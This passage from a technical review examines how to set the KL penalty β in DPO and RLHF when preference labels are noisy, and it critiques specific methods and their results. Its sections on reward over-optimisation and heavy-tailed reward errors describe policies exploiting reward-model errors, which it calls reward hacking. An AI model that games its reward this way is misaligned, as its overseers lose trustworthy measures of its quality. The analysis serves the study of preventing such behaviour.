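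SP²DPO has its intended effect in a short run. At h = 0, the clear pair has almost five times the gradient weight of the close one. If the two margins grow together, the clear pair has the larger weight until both margins reach about 10. The rule from He and colleagues therefore suits runs that stop while margins are small, and a team using it should check the margins on its highest-β pairs.

### MixDPO: a distribution of β

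MixDPO doesn't choose a β for each pair. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, assume that people differ in how sharply they distinguish between responses, and treat β as a random variable with a distribution q. The loss for one pair is

−log E[σ(βh)],

where the expectation runs over β drawn from q. Training adjusts the parameters of q along with the model. Imai and colleagues try a log-normal distribution, which they approximate with 16 random draws per update, and a gamma distribution, for which the expectation has an exact formula. They describe the starting distributions as having a mean of about 0.1, but their parameters give 0.12.

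All pairs share the same q, but averaging over it changes how the pull varies with the margin. Suppose β is 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability. At h = 0, the pull is 0.05, the same as for a fixed β of 0.1. At h = 30, the two pulls are nearly equal, but at h = −30, averaging gives 0.047 and the fixed β gives 0.095. The pull is weaker there because the lower β makes the contradicted label more probable and so gets most of the weight. MixDPO may therefore help by limiting the influence of wrong labels, even if people do not differ in sensitivity.

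#### Results on three datasets

Imai and colleagues used Anthropic HH, the English part of Community Alignment, and PRISM, which covers more than 1,500 annotators with varied backgrounds. They trained Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each trained model with its starting version on 425 prompts per dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Dataset and model | DPO, β = 0.1 | Log-normal | Gamma |
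|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 50.4 | 58.3 | 61.4 |
| PRISM, Llama | 64.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 36.9 | 41.8 | 46.3 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 66.5 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3 | 72.0 | 56.9 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.1 | 73.8 | 52.8 |

The log-normal version improves on DPO in five of six cases. The gamma version has both the largest gains and the largest losses. In paired tests on raw win rates, five of the twelve differences from DPO were significant. Three were gains, all with Pythia, and two were losses, both for the gamma version on Anthropic HH.

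The DPO baseline used a single β of 0.1, while MixDPO was tried with two distributions of β and three learning rates for their parameters. On Community Alignment, all three Pythia models trained with DPO lost to the starting model more often than they won, so β = 0.1 was a poor choice there. Without a sweep of the baseline's β, MixDPO's gains could come from a better average β rather than from varying β between pairs.

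Imai and colleagues also report that MixDPO raised the average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses for the demographic groups in PRISM. They take this as a sign that the model preserves the preferences of smaller groups. But a lower fixed β can also widen such gaps without changing how the model treats one group relative to another.

#### What identifies the distribution

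Economists use the same kind of model, called mixed logit, to study how people differ in their sensitivity to price or travel time. They observe the prices and times, so they can infer the distribution of sensitivities from how choices change with them. In MixDPO, h takes the place of price, but it is an output of the network and changes during training.

When each prompt has only one pair, a flexible enough network can therefore fit the labels equally well under many distributions of β. It can predict an 88% preference with h = 20 if β is fixed at 0.1, or with h ≈ 25.6 if β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. It can adjust h similarly for every other pair. More labels on the same pairs would make the 88% estimate more precise but would not show which distribution is right.

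Comparing three or more responses to the same prompt can give some information about the shape of β's distribution, if MixDPO's other assumptions hold. This is because the margins must add up, so h for A over C equals h for A over B plus h for B over C. Stretching the margins by different factors breaks this rule. The comparisons still can't determine the distribution's scale, because halving every β and doubling every h leaves the loss unchanged.

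In practice, the architecture, the optimiser and when training stops all limit h, and the learned distribution depends on those limits. This weakens the claim that MixDPO measures how much preferences vary within a dataset. Imai and colleagues track the variance of β, which fell faster on Anthropic HH than on the other two datasets, but the mean fell too. For a gamma distribution with a fixed shape, halving the mean divides the variance by four without changing the relative spread. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better measure.

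A falling mean may also explain the losses on Anthropic HH. A lower mean weakens the KL penalty, so the models may have moved too far from the reference model. If the distribution had only narrowed around its starting mean, MixDPO would have become ordinary DPO with a β near 0.12 and should have scored about as well. The labels contain no information about how strong a penalty the developer wants, so a team that learns β from them should at least fix its mean.

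### RMiPO: changing the target margin

Another way to treat pairs differently is to leave β alone and change the margin that the loss demands. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, do this in RMiPO, a method based on SimPO. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(R − γ),

where R is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. There is no reference model, so β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. A larger γ strengthens the pull on a pair and keeps it going for longer.

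The signal is pointwise mutual information, log(π(y | x)/π(y)), which measures how much more probable a response becomes once the model has seen the prompt. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" scores low because it is likely after almost any prompt. With D for the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the rule is

γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−max(0, D)).

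Pairs that the signal separates clearly get a γ near the minimum, and ambiguous pairs get a larger one. If D is zero or negative, γ is at its maximum. The method therefore pulls harder on ambiguous pairs and on pairs where the signal contradicts the label, including pairs with flipped labels. γ also falls quickly as D grows, and at D = 5 the exponential is already below 0.01. If D is computed over whole responses, where differences of this size are common, γ will often be close to one of its two limits.

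Changing β changes the solution as well as the steepness of the logistic function. With enough labels on a pair, training fixes the value of R, and R contains β, so a larger β leaves a smaller difference in log-probability. Liao and colleagues justify adapting only γ by arguing that β affects only the steepness, but in their own test DPO's MT-Bench score also changes sharply with β.

Starting from instruction-tuned models, RMiPO reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 49.1% with Llama 3 and 38.1% with Mistral, compared with 40.3% and 26.8% for DPO. SimPER, which Liao and colleagues describe as a parameter-free objective based on perplexity, is a more informative comparison. It scored 48.5% and 37.8%. Starting from base models, RMiPO and SimPER both scored 25.2% with Llama 3, and they scored 22.3% and 22.4% respectively with Mistral. Adapting γ to each pair therefore made little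 difference compared with having no γ. RMiPO took 6.75 hours to train, compared with nearly 8 for DPO and 6.17 for SimPO.

The same comparison includes ε-DPO. Its AlpacaEval 2 scores for the instruction-tuned models are identical to those Lee and colleagues published, so they do not count as a replication. Starting from base models, ε-DPO scored 22.0% with Mistral and 26.0% with Llama 3, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO. If Liao and colleagues produced these base-model scores themselves, the scores independently support ε-DPO's advantage over DPO, but not the claim that this advantage comes from treating pairs differently.

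### The schedules compared

The table includes the two batch methods from the previous section. Gains are in percentage points of length-controlled win rate unless it says otherwise.

| Method | β for clearer pairs | Reason given | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO (batch) | Higher | Hold back updates on uninformative pairs | Own DPO runs, β not stated | +2.6 and +2.9 |
| DualLoop-DPO (batch) | Lower | Strengthen updates on uncertain pairs | Best of three fixed values | Won 86% of direct comparisons |
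| ε-DPO | Usually lower, by about 1% per step | Strengthen updates on confusing pairs | DPO scores copied from *SimPO* | +6.1 and +8.8 |
| Adaptive scaling | Lower | Let clear pairs reach larger reward gaps | Own DPO run with the best win rate | +2.6 (raw win rate, one variant) |
| SP²DPO, default | Higher | Enforce large, certain differences | Best of three fixed values | −0.6, −0.1 and −0.6 |
| MixDPO, log-normal | Same distribution for all | Model differences in sensitivity | DPO with β = 0.1 | −1.0 to +7.9 |
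| MixDPO, gamma | Same distribution for all | Model differences in sensitivity | DPO with β = 0.1 | −18.3 to +11.0 |
| RMiPO | Unchanged, with a smaller γ | Keep training on ambiguous pairs | Same DPO scores as ε-DPO | +8.8 and +11.3 |

Researchers have reported gains both from raising β for clear pairs and from lowering it, so a gain over DPO is weak evidence for either direction. The baselines differ too much for readers to rank the methods by the last column.

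The direction is easiest to test with SP²DPO, because its ratings exist before training starts. A team could reverse the formula, so that the pairs with the smallest product of magnitude and confidence get the largest β, and then rescale the values to keep the same average. They could then train with the original schedule, the reversed schedule and a fixed β equal to that average, using several seeds for each, to see whether the direction matters.

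## Setting the KL penalty when a separate reward model is trained

A team that trains a separate reward model cannot give a doubtful label its own β, because the KL penalty applies only to newly generated responses, which have no labels. Label noise affects policy training only through the reward model's scores, by changing how large they are and how often they rank two responses wrongly.

### When the noise scale doubles

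With unlimited labels, doubling the noise scale τ halves every score that the reward model learns, so halving β would restore the original solution.

With a limited number of labels, the reward model also ranks some pairs of responses in the wrong order. Rescaling the scores, for example by doubling them, can't correct these errors because it doesn't change the order. Suppose 21 labels compare two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.5. At τ = 1, each label favours the better response with probability 62%, and the majority favours the worse one about 12% of the time. At τ = 2, these probabilities are 56% and 28%.

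A simple model combines the two effects. Let the true rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The reward model gives each response the score

r̂ = r/τ + e,

where e is an independent normal error with standard deviation s. Near a tie, the sampling error in the fitted gap depends mainly on the number of labels and hardly at all on τ, so let s = 0.5 at both noise levels. Reinforcement learning at its optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r̂/β). For normal variables, this gives

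gain in true reward = 1/(τβ),  KL = (1/τ² + s²)/(2β²).

Suppose the developer wants a penalty of λ = 0.4 on true reward. The last column of the table gives the quantity to maximise. KL divergences are in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| τ | β | KL | Gain in true reward | Gain − 0.4 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (best value) | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
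| 2 | 0.40 (best value) | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.32 (same KL as at τ = 1) | 2.50 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.25 (halved) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Halving β restores the original gain, but at a divergence of 4 nats instead of 2.5, and it gives the worst result in the table. Leaving β alone is almost as good as the best value. In general, the best β in this model is

β = λ(1/τ + s²τ).

The first term reflects the calibration argument for a lower β. The second term comes from ranking errors and grows with the noise. With s = 0.5, the best β falls until τ reaches 2 and then rises. When there are enough labels that s is close to zero, only the first term remains, and halving β is right.

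Shrinking the reward model's scores towards the average for the prompt can account for the second term. At τ = 2, half the variance in the scores is error, so the best estimate of r/τ is half the score. With these smaller scores, the best β is again λ/τ, or 0.2. Shrinkage can also differ between prompts, depending on how well the labels determine the reward, while β stays the same.

### Steering towards a target divergence

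Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues introduced a way to avoid choosing β directly in their 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The developer chooses a target KL divergence, and after each step a controller computes the relative error

error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × error. If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 steps to double. The limit stops one unusual batch from changing β much.

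DualLoop-DPO's slow loop follows a similar rule, but a higher β there also strengthens early updates. In reinforcement learning, β multiplies only the penalty, so raising it always pulls the model more strongly towards the reference model.

The controller compensates for the size of the scores without measuring it. If noisier labels shrink the scores, the model moves less from the reference model, and the controller lowers β until the divergence reaches the target again. In the example, β would settle at 0.32. But the controller doesn't account for label quality, so the target stays at 2.5 nats even though the best divergence has fallen to 1.56 nats. A team with noisier labels has to lower the target manually, after comparing responses from runs with several targets.

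Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, scale the penalty by the size of the reward instead. They trained a model to locate items on a screen from a written instruction, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each response could earn up to 2 points under fixed rules for format and accuracy. They multiplied β by the reward divided by 2 because they reasoned that high rewards are the most likely to cause over-optimisation.

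On the ScreenSpot benchmark, a fixed β of 0.04 gave 83.4% accuracy, no penalty gave 84.7%, and a fixed β of 0.0001 gave 85.6%. Scaling the penalty at β = 0.0001 raised accuracy to 87.4%, but scaling it at β = 0.000001 gave only 77.5%. The last result is odd because a penalty that small should perform about as well as none. Unless something else went wrong in that run, results may vary by several points between runs, which makes the 1.8-point gain from scaling uncertain. The scaling rule also treats a response that deserves its high reward the same as one that the reward function overrates.

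### Using the reward model's uncertainty

Disagreement among several reward models comes closer to measuring what the labels leave undetermined. A team can raise β on prompts where the models disagree, or subtract a multiple of the disagreement from each response's reward.

Suppose five reward models score two responses that the reference model finds equally likely. Response A averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and response B averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. At β = 0.5, the optimal model favours B by odds of 2.7 to 1. Raising β to 1 reduces the odds to 1.6 to 1, but B stays ahead at any β. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, so at β = 0.5 the optimal model favours A by 2.2 to 1.

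If the scores are unbiased, B is the better choice on average in a single comparison. Subtracting the disagreement may still help in training, which picks high scorers from many responses, because many of those will owe their scores to errors. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier work in which such pessimistic adjustments and ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. One of the cited papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Neither method corrects a bias that all the reward models share.

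Uncertainty matters more as the model moves away from the responses that the labellers saw. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on the difference between a model's average score and its average true reward. The bound is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by

C = √(1 + χ²),

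where χ² is a measure of how far the trained model's responses have moved from that distribution. If the training responses came from the reference model and the log-ratios are normally distributed, C equals e^K at a KL divergence of K nats. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 could then grow to 0.14 at 1 nat and 0.61 at 2.5 nats. If noisier labels double the reward model's error, the divergence has to fall by log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats to keep the same bound. These are worst cases, in which the model moves exactly to the responses that the reward model most overrates.

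### Over-optimisation with noisy labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in 2022 by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. As the trained model moved away from its reference, the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. They also varied the number of labels but found no simple rule for its effect.

Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M labels and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

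√min(log M, K).

The formula comes from a selection problem. The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M pairwise labels can cover at most 2M responses, and a KL budget of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K responses. The smaller of 2M and e^K determines the gain. The full bound replaces M with pM, where p is the share of labelled responses that are relevant to a new prompt.

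Bradley-Terry noise doesn't change this upper bound, but it lowers the gain that the proof can guarantee. The size of the reduction depends on the noise scale relative to the spread of true rewards.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget K that grows with log(pM), where M is the number of labels. Ten times as many labels would justify 2.3 more nats, or about 1.2 if the budget is based on the guaranteed gain, which depends on √M. Since p is unknown, the rule can guide changes to a budget but not the choice of an initial one. The effect on β is small. For normally distributed scores, β equals their standard deviation divided by √(2K). With p = 1 and K = log M, going from 3,000 to 300,000 labels lowers β by a fifth.

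In this theory, the gain levels off once the budget exceeds what the labels support, but does not fall. The proof uses the best possible estimate of each reward given the labels, so the average score of any policy equals its expected true reward. The gain can fall only if the reward model scores some responses higher than the labels justify. Shrinking the scores more accurately can therefore reduce over-optimisation without a higher β.

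In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used the trained models to select from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones. These errors were concentrated on close pairs, where they do less harm, so they are not equivalent to flipping labels at a constant rate.

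The highest gain at each dataset size M followed √log M with an R² of 0.947 to 0.963 with noise, compared with 0.970 to 0.992 without it. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted the noisy results slightly better. A good fit means that the curve keeps its shape under noise, but the gains could still be smaller. In the simplest form of the law, losing 90% of 300,000 labels would lower √log M by only 10%, so the trend could persist under heavy noise.

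The study is of limited help in choosing β. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold reward, which a real team can't see. They fitted the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurred, so their experiments test the recommended budget only indirectly. They also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and used no human labels.

### When no β is large enough

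All these calculations assume that extreme errors in the reward are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail if they are not. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, without being any better than that model.

Suppose the share of responses with an error above t is t⁻³. A policy that gives a response with an error of 10,000 in 1% of its answers raises its average score by 100. The reference model produces such responses with a probability of 10⁻¹², so the KL divergence is about

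0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats.

Even at β = 10, the penalty is only 2.2. Selecting for still larger errors increases the gain relative to the penalty, because the gain grows in proportion to t and the penalty only with log t. True quality hardly changes, because the other 99% of answers stay the same. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase in score would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

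Exponential tails fall between these cases. If the share of errors above t is e^(−t/b), reaching an error of t raises the score by t and the penalty by about βt/b, so the penalty outweighs the gain only if β is greater than b.

Noisy labels alone are unlikely to cause heavy tails, since a score fitted to many labels has roughly normal sampling error. The greater danger is in responses unlike any that people labelled, where the score depends on how the network extrapolates. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of open reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. The reference model would also almost never generate a one-in-a-trillion response during training, so the policy would have to reach it through more common responses that also earn high scores. Capping the scores is an easy precaution that limits how much any error can raise them.

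Clipping the penalty has the opposite effect. Tang and colleagues analyse the common practice of clipping each response's log-ratio, log(π/π₀), to a fixed range for stability. With a limit of 10 and β = 0.1, the penalty on a response can't exceed 1 unit of reward, however improbable the response is under the reference model. A team that clips the log-ratio should therefore cap the reward too.

### Training with checkable answers

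In reasoning training, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward for a match. Developers set β very low for this training, or to zero. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used 0.001 for PPO, 0.005 for GRPO and zero for their own method. To test the choice of zero, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems. On the MATH benchmark, β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 gave accuracies of 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3%. Accuracy also fell with each increase in β on four other benchmarks.

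The differences are small, and the five benchmarks tested the same three settings, so their results are not independent. Xu and colleagues also observed a noticeable decline in long runs at β = 0. Their method penalises wrong answers more strongly than it rewards right ones, which they say makes it less dependent on a KL penalty than PPO or GRPO. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a tiny positive β did better than zero.

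These results don't settle how to train on noisy human preferences, because a program that checks answers stays about as accurate however far the model moves from the reference model. As β falls towards zero, the optimal model gives only answers that pass the check, which is what the developer wants. When a reward model replaces the program, the optimal model gives only the responses that the reward model scores highest, and many of those scores are too high.

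Wrong reference answers are a closer comparison. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems with GRPO and replaced some of the reference answers with wrong ones. If the model never produced the wrong answer to a problem, no response earned a reward and the model learned nothing from that problem. If it sometimes did, training reinforced the mistake. With 90% of answers wrong, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 36.2% when the model never produced the wrong answers and 21.7% when it did, compared with 24.8% before training.

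Yang and colleagues also derive the share of wrong labels at which training starts to favour the wrong answers:

critical share = (γG₁ − βD)/(γG₁ + G₂).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the average strengths of the updates from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how much training on the correctly labelled problems helps on the others. D is the reference model's log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one. According to this formula, a larger β makes training less tolerant of wrong labels whenever the reference model favours the right answer.

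The sign of the βD term is probably wrong. The paper's KL gradient contains log(π/π₀), which is zero at the start of training, so the penalty has no effect until the model moves away from π₀. If wrong labels then make the right answer less likely, the penalty pulls its probability back up. When the two answers are equally likely, the log-odds of the right answer have fallen by D, and this pull is proportional to βD. Balancing it against the push from the labels gives the same formula with +βD, so a larger β makes training more tolerant of wrong labels.

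The experiments can't show which sign is right, because every run used β = 0.001. If γG₁ and G₂ are both 0.5 and the reference model gives the right answer three times the probability of the wrong one, this β moves the critical share only 0.1 percentage points from 50%. With the corrected sign, β = 0.1 would raise it to 61%. Runs at several values of β, with about half the labels wrong, would test the prediction.

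A β from reasoning training also doesn't carry over directly to a reward model, even under the same algorithm. GRPO divides each response's reward by the standard deviation within its group, so a team has no reason to lower β when noise shrinks the scores. But the division also makes close comparisons count as much as clear ones. Scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 produce the same updates as scores of 1, 0 and −1, even though the differences in the first set may be entirely error. With noisy preferences, a team could skip the division or drop groups whose scores differ by less than the reward model's typical error.

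## Correcting for noisy labels while β stays fixed

Flipped labels limit how large the log-ratio margin h can grow. Lowering β can partly offset this limit, but a given reduction suits only one size of reward gap. A developer can instead keep β at the value that gives the right KL penalty and account for the label errors in the loss. The right loss depends on how much the developer knows about those errors.

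### Three losses for a known flip rate

Suppose every label has the same known probability η of being flipped. Let ℓ(h) = −log σ(βh) be the DPO loss on the recorded label, and ℓ(−h) the loss if the label were reversed.

Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO, treats the recorded label as correct with probability 1 − η and averages the two losses:

smoothed loss = (1 − η)ℓ(h) + ηℓ(−h).

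Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a loss whose average over flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. Let A be the corrected loss when the record favours y₁, B the corrected loss when it favours y₂, and h the margin in favour of y₁. The requirement gives two equations:

(1 − η)A + ηB = ℓ(h),  ηA + (1 − η)B = ℓ(−h).

Solving for A gives

unbiased loss = [(1 − η)ℓ(h) − ηℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2η).

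Smoothing adds a share of the reversed loss, and the unbiased loss subtracts one.

A third option is the exact likelihood of the record, flips included:

exact loss = −log[(1 − η)σ(βh) + ησ(−βh)].

Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside as biased because its average value differs from the clean loss's. With unlimited labels on a pair, however, it is still lowest at the correct point, where σ(βh) equals the clean choice probability p.

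#### Many labels on one pair

For the medical pair with the missing caveat, p = 0.9, and a flip rate of η = 0.2 lowers the recorded share to 74%. At β = 0.1, plain DPO would give h = 22 on clean labels but gives 10.5 on the flipped ones. The unbiased and exact losses both reach 22 because they recover the clean share as (0.74 − η)/(1 − 2η) = 0.9.

Label smoothing moves the margin in the wrong direction because the recorded labels already include the flips, and smoothing applies them a second time. It fits a share of η + (1 − 2η) × 0.74 ≈ 64%, which gives h = 5.9. Liang and colleagues show that flips leave the smoothed solution unchanged only if the assumed rate is 50%, but at that rate the model stays at h = 0 and learns nothing.

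The next table shows the final margin on this pair when the true flip rate is 20% and the team assumes some other rate.

| Assumed flip rate | h, label smoothing | h, unbiased or exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| 20% | 5.9 | 22.0 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 38.9 |
| 30% | 3.9 | No limit |

With the unbiased and exact losses, overestimating the rate does more damage than underestimating it. If the assumed rate is 30%, no pair should have a recorded share above 70%. The observed 74% would then imply more than complete agreement, and h grows without limit. A team can estimate the rate by checking 400 pairs with obvious answers. If 80 labels are wrong, the estimate is 20% with a standard error of 2 points, and assuming 18% is safer than assuming 22%.

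The correction also assumes that the errors are flips. If the 74% came from a close comparison or a large noise scale, assuming a 20% flip rate would wrongly double the margin.

#### One label on one pair

Most pairs have a single label, so how the pull on h changes during training matters more than where the average loss is lowest. The table gives the pull at β = 0.1 and η = 0.2.

| Log-ratio margin h | DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss | Exact loss |
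|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.068 | 0.121 | 0.023 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| 13.9 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 0.005 | −0.015 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Label smoothing stops widening the margin at h = 13.9 and narrows it beyond that, which limits how strongly a model can memorise a doubtful label. The pull of the unbiased loss never falls below βη/(1 − 2η) ≈ 0.033, and the loss has no lower bound, so a model with enough capacity can keep reducing it by widening the margin on every pair, including the flipped ones. The exact loss pulls weakly where the label contradicts the model, so a model that has learned the general pattern is less affected by the exceptions.

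At h = 0, where training starts, the three losses only rescale DPO's gradient, by factors of 0.6, 1.67 and 0.6. AdamW cancels a factor shared by all pairs, so the choice of loss hardly matters in a very short run.

#### Results for smoothing and the unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, DPO averaged 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the unbiased loss 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The test suits a loss that never stops pushing the model towards positive reviews, because the score is capped at 1, so the model can keep moving in that direction without lowering it, and the comparison does not hold KL divergence equal.

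Training a separate reward model on the same labels and then running PPO gave 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing may do better here because it shrinks the scores but keeps their order.

Other teams found smaller benefits. With 40% of labels flipped in the Anthropic HH dialogues, Wu and colleagues measured win rates of 49.0% for DPO, 45.7% for smoothing and 53.5% for the unbiased loss. On UltraFeedback with a Mistral model, Liang and colleagues found 82.7% for DPO, 58.9% for smoothing and 83.2% for the unbiased loss. Both corrections helped on forum-post summaries with Llama 2, where DPO scored 35.2%, smoothing 43.0% and the unbiased loss 46.0%.

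Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound under which the unbiased loss needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels. Flips reduce the Fisher information of a label on a tie by the same factor.

### Losses for unknown or uneven noise

Three methods work without a known flip rate. Dr. DPO and ROPO reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model, and FA-DPO estimates a flip rate for each pair.

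#### Dr. DPO

In Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues replace the average of the DPO losses with

−β′ log E[σ(βh)^(1/β′)],

where the expectation runs over pairs and β′ is a second coefficient, unrelated to the KL penalty. Its default is 1. The gradient of this loss is that of DPO with each pair weighted in proportion to σ(βh)^(1/β′), so pairs whose labels the model finds improbable count for less. Under DPO, a pair with an implicit reward margin of −2 pulls about seven times as hard as one with a margin of +2. With β′ = 1, the two pull equally hard. As β′ grows, the loss approaches ordinary DPO.

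Wu and colleagues derive the loss from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst case among datasets similar to the real one. But their formula maximises the likelihood over those datasets, so training uses the most favourable case. That is the right choice for ignoring bad labels, but it gives no worst-case protection.

Each pair's weight is relative to the other pairs in the batch. If the code computes the expectation over a micro-batch of one pair, that pair's weight is always 1 and Dr. DPO becomes DPO.

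#### ROPO

Liang and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss. Up to a constant factor, their loss is

−log σ(βh) + α · σ(−βh),

with α = 14 in their main experiments. The added term is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. At a flip rate of η, its average is

(1 − η)σ(−βh) + ησ(βh) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(−βh).

Flips raise this curve and flatten it but do not move its minimum, so the loss doesn't need an estimate of η.

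However, ROPO's term is lowest when the model is certain, even if only 51% of people prefer the response. On a pair where 60% of labels favour one response, the combined loss is lowest at a prediction of 88%. At β = 0.1, that means h = 20, whereas DPO would give h = 4. ROPO therefore exaggerates preferences when people are divided.

Between rounds of training, the method also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then generates new responses to the prompts from those pairs and treats them as worse than the original responses.

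#### FA-DPO

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents FA-DPO, which uses the exact loss with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts that rate from the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, their log-probabilities and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the language model. If the estimated rate passes 50%, the pair's gradient reverses.

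Xu and colleagues prove that the exact loss has the same minimum as training on clean labels if the flip rates are correct. Those rates cannot be estimated from the labels alone. A recorded share of 74% fits p = 0.9 with 20% flips and p = 0.74 with no flips equally well. The regression can distinguish these explanations only if errors depend on its features in a way that true preferences do not.

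The likelihood also stays the same if every preference is reversed and every flip rate ε becomes 1 − ε, so training needs a good starting point. With 20% of labels flipped, letting the regression learn first from a partly trained language model raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

#### Results with injected flips

The table gives win rates in per cent. Each study used its own opponent and judge, so only differences within a row are meaningful. The Dr. DPO and ROPO studies flipped labels at random, while the FA-DPO study made the flips depend on features of the pair.

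| Method, dataset and model | DPO, no added flips | Method, no added flips | DPO, 40% flips | Method, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | 54.4 | 56.7 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| ROPO, UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.7 | 87.7 |
| ROPO, forum summaries, Mistral 7B | 63.0 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 75.8 |
| ROPO, forum summaries, Llama 2 7B | 56.8 | 78.8 | 35.2 | 79.2 |
| FA-DPO, UltraFeedback, Pythia 1B | 67.0 | 66.9 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
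| FA-DPO, HH Golden, Pythia 1B | 87.0 | 88.7 | 26.9 | 78.6 |

Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, although its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so its 12.7-point lead over DPO in win rate is probably partly luck. Dr. DPO didn't gain this lead by moving further from the reference model, since its KL divergence was 8.0 and DPO's was 8.3, both at β = 0.1. The accuracy results are more consistent, with Dr. DPO beating DPO by 2.6 to 4.1 points at all five noise levels.

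ROPO's largest gains are on summaries, where it leads by 16 and 22 points even without added label flips. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the dataset already contains many errors. But ROPO's newly generated responses and sharper preferences could also help on clean labels.

The ROPO paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but its test on UltraFeedback does not support this. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate by 3.7 points, filtering raised it by another 1.7, and adding the new responses lowered it by 0.4. Without added flips, the loss alone lowered the win rate by 1.4 points.

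Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on label noise that was unusually easy to correct. They built a logistic model of flips and reversed every pair with a predicted flip probability above 0.8. These probabilities correlated at 0.95 with the average length of the two responses, so the procedure was close to reversing the longest pairs. FA-DPO's regression included length features, so it could learn to undo those reversals. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% flips (70.8%) than with 10% (67.2%). With the original labels, its win rates were within 2 points of DPO's. The experiments show that the method can undo errors that its features predict, but not that real labels contain many such errors.

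### Target margins

A developer can also add an offset γ, like the one in RMiPO, to the DPO loss, so that some pairs need a larger margin than others:

−log σ(βh − γ).

The offset γ, or target margin, shifts the pull curve by γ/β along h. At β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the pull at h = 0 rises from 0.050 to 0.073, and the pull fades to any given level 10 units of h later. Changing β cannot do this, because a β that strengthens the early pull also makes it fade sooner.

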